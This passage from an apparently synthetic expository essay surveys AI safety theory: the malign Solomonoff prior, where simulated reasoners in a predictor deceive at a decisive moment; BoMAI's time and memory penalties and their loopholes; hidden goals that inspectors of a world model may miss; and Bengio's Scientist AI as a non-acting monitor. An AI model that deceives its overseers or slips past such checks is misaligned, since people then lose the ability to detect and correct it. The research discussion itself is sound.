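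Xu guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading one cell could fit into about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. A program that simulates our universe is the obvious alternative, but it must also specify where in that universe the observations come from, which could take many bits. The beings in the Game of Life can concentrate on the worlds and decisions that matter to them. If these are one world in a million to a billion and one decision in a thousand, as Xu suggests, concentrating on them gives an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits of program length.

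Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then misleads doesn't have to be longer than one that only predicts well, because the deception follows from the aims of the simulated beings and nobody has to write it into the program. An inspector reading the program would find only the rules of a simple universe, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. They could understand every line and still have no idea what the program would eventually predict. To find out, they would have to run it for an enormous number of steps and recognise the simulated beings in the resulting patterns.

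Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world, so it needs bits to specify where a robot's sensors are among all the places where observations could arise. Simulated beings who care only about decision-makers need fewer of these bits, because their focus already narrows down the location.

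Wyeth still thinks that the prior is probably harmless in practice, because the argument works only if so many conditions hold. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want the same. Their program also loses probability as time passes without any intervention. Each condition is possible, but there is no good way to estimate how often they would all hold. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument doesn't really depend on Solomonoff's prior. If that is right, changing the prior may not be enough to answer it.

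### Would limits on time or memory keep them out?

The draft of BoMAI that Cohen opened to criticism penalised running time instead of memory. Cohen argued that this would penalise programs that simulate reasoners. Suppose program A is a fast method for predicting the operator, and program B simulates aliens who decide to use the same method until they see a chance to mislead the agent. Program B is slower because it has to simulate the aliens as well as run the method.

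Wei Dai replied that B might be shorter. A fast method for predicting a human could be long and full of special tricks, while a short program might produce beings clever enough to invent that method. If the penalty for slowness is mild, the shorter program ranks higher. Neither could prove the point, but Cohen expected good prediction methods to have short descriptions of their own and thought that running one inside a simulated world would almost certainly make it at least twice as slow.

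If the penalty is extremely severe, the best model just outputs random bits, which is safe but useless. Relaxing the penalty makes the agent more capable and may at some point make it dangerous. Cohen suggested starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it gradually. Wei Dai objected that nobody knows how wide the range of safe and useful penalties is, so the designers could pass through it without noticing.

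Christiano also found a loophole in the draft, which penalised a model's running time but not the computation needed to produce the model's description. A short program could therefore calculate the predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and store them in a table, so that the model only had to look them up. Cohen accepted the criticism and estimated a one in five chance that simulated reasoners would dominate the draft's predictions at some stage.

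The published memory penalty counts against models that simulate a civilisation during an episode. But models have unlimited memory between episodes. The theorem also still allows any finite number of bad episodes, and a single one could cause serious harm.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter prefers a firm limit, with a mixture of all programs up to a certain length and running time. Such a mixture has an error bound similar to Solomonoff's, relative to any predictor within the limits. Another commenter points out that the limit would usually exclude an exact simulation of our universe, which takes too much computation. The mixture would then have to rely on fast predictors, and one of these might be a reasoner with aims.

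The error bound would not rule this out. Each time a program gives a probability of one in a million to what actually happens, it adds about 20 bits to the total error. A bound of 500 bits allows 25 such mistakes, and a program with aims of its own would need only one at the right moment.

### Goals that the world model does not contain

Even a complete and correct reading of an agent's beliefs may not reveal its goal. AIXI's goal is fixed by definition as the sum of rewards in its equation. A commenter on "The AIXI perspective on AI Safety" objects that the theory therefore leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers trained it for. Training a neural network with rewards changes its parameters, but the network need not end up with reward as its goal.

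The essay argues in reply that beliefs and goals are harder to separate than this suggests. AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from, so a false belief about their source can make it behave as if it had the wrong goal. The memory model is an example, and an inspector could find it by reading the world model. The essay also predicts that systems trained on a very wide range of tasks will become more like AIXI, because pursuing reward is the one thing that worked in all of them.

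But the author describes several ways this could fail. A system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, and the difference might appear only in unfamiliar circumstances. It might change its aims after reflecting on its own situation, or behave unpredictably once the rewards stop. The author considers some of these failures less likely than before but doesn't recommend assuming there is no problem.

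Whether inspectors could find an agent's goal depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The MC-AIXI agent has a separate planner with an explicit goal, so inspectors could check the goal even though the agent's context trees are hard to read. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, a language model wrote a readable program of each game but also chose the actions, and any goals it had acquired in training would be in its parameters rather than in the program.

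An inspector could use the readable model to calculate the best plan for the stated goal and compare it with what the agent does. A large difference would show that something else influences the choice. A match would be weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the stated goal, since the same action often serves different goals. An agent built to get diamonds and one built to get money might both begin by opening a mine.

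### Scientist AI, a world model without an agent

Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid acquired goals by building a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Their Scientist AI has two parts. One generates explicit theories about the causes of the data and weights them by length and fit, as Solomonoff's mixture does with programs. The other, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions with probabilities averaged over the theories.

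Averaging over theories matters when the system checks another AI's actions. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause a disaster, a system that picks one theory may miss the danger. The Scientist AI would average the two predictions and put the probability of disaster at about 50%, so a safety rule with any reasonable threshold would block the action.

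The design is also meant to keep the system from acquiring aims. The system receives no reward for events in the world and keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which prevents the system from choosing a self-fulfilling prediction.

The theories would consist of readable statements connected by cause and effect. This would partly address the problem of ontology identification, because the theories would use human terms from the start. The system would also distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", and treat the second as only one possible cause of the first. A model that only predicts text does not need this distinction.

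Limited computing power could make the theories more useful to readers, because it favours shortcuts like the fact about gliders in the Game of Life. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to prefer approximate theories from chemistry or biology to the laws of quantum physics when the approximations predict better with the available computation. They also expect the limit to count against theories that do a lot of computing the data don't require. Those would include many theories that contain simulated civilisations, but this expectation relies on the same kind of argument as the running-time penalty in the BoMAI draft.

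Much of the research plan proposed by Bengio and colleagues remains untested. When they wrote it, the training methods had worked only for small theories in narrow fields. The search for theories can also miss a good one, and the language for expressing them is still undecided. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system block dangerous questions and answers, together with laws and other controls on use.

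The inference machine would also remain hard to read. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but pours a glass by intuition. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the network's immediate answers would generally stay opaque. An inspector who had read and approved every theory would still have to test whether the network's answers follow from those theories.
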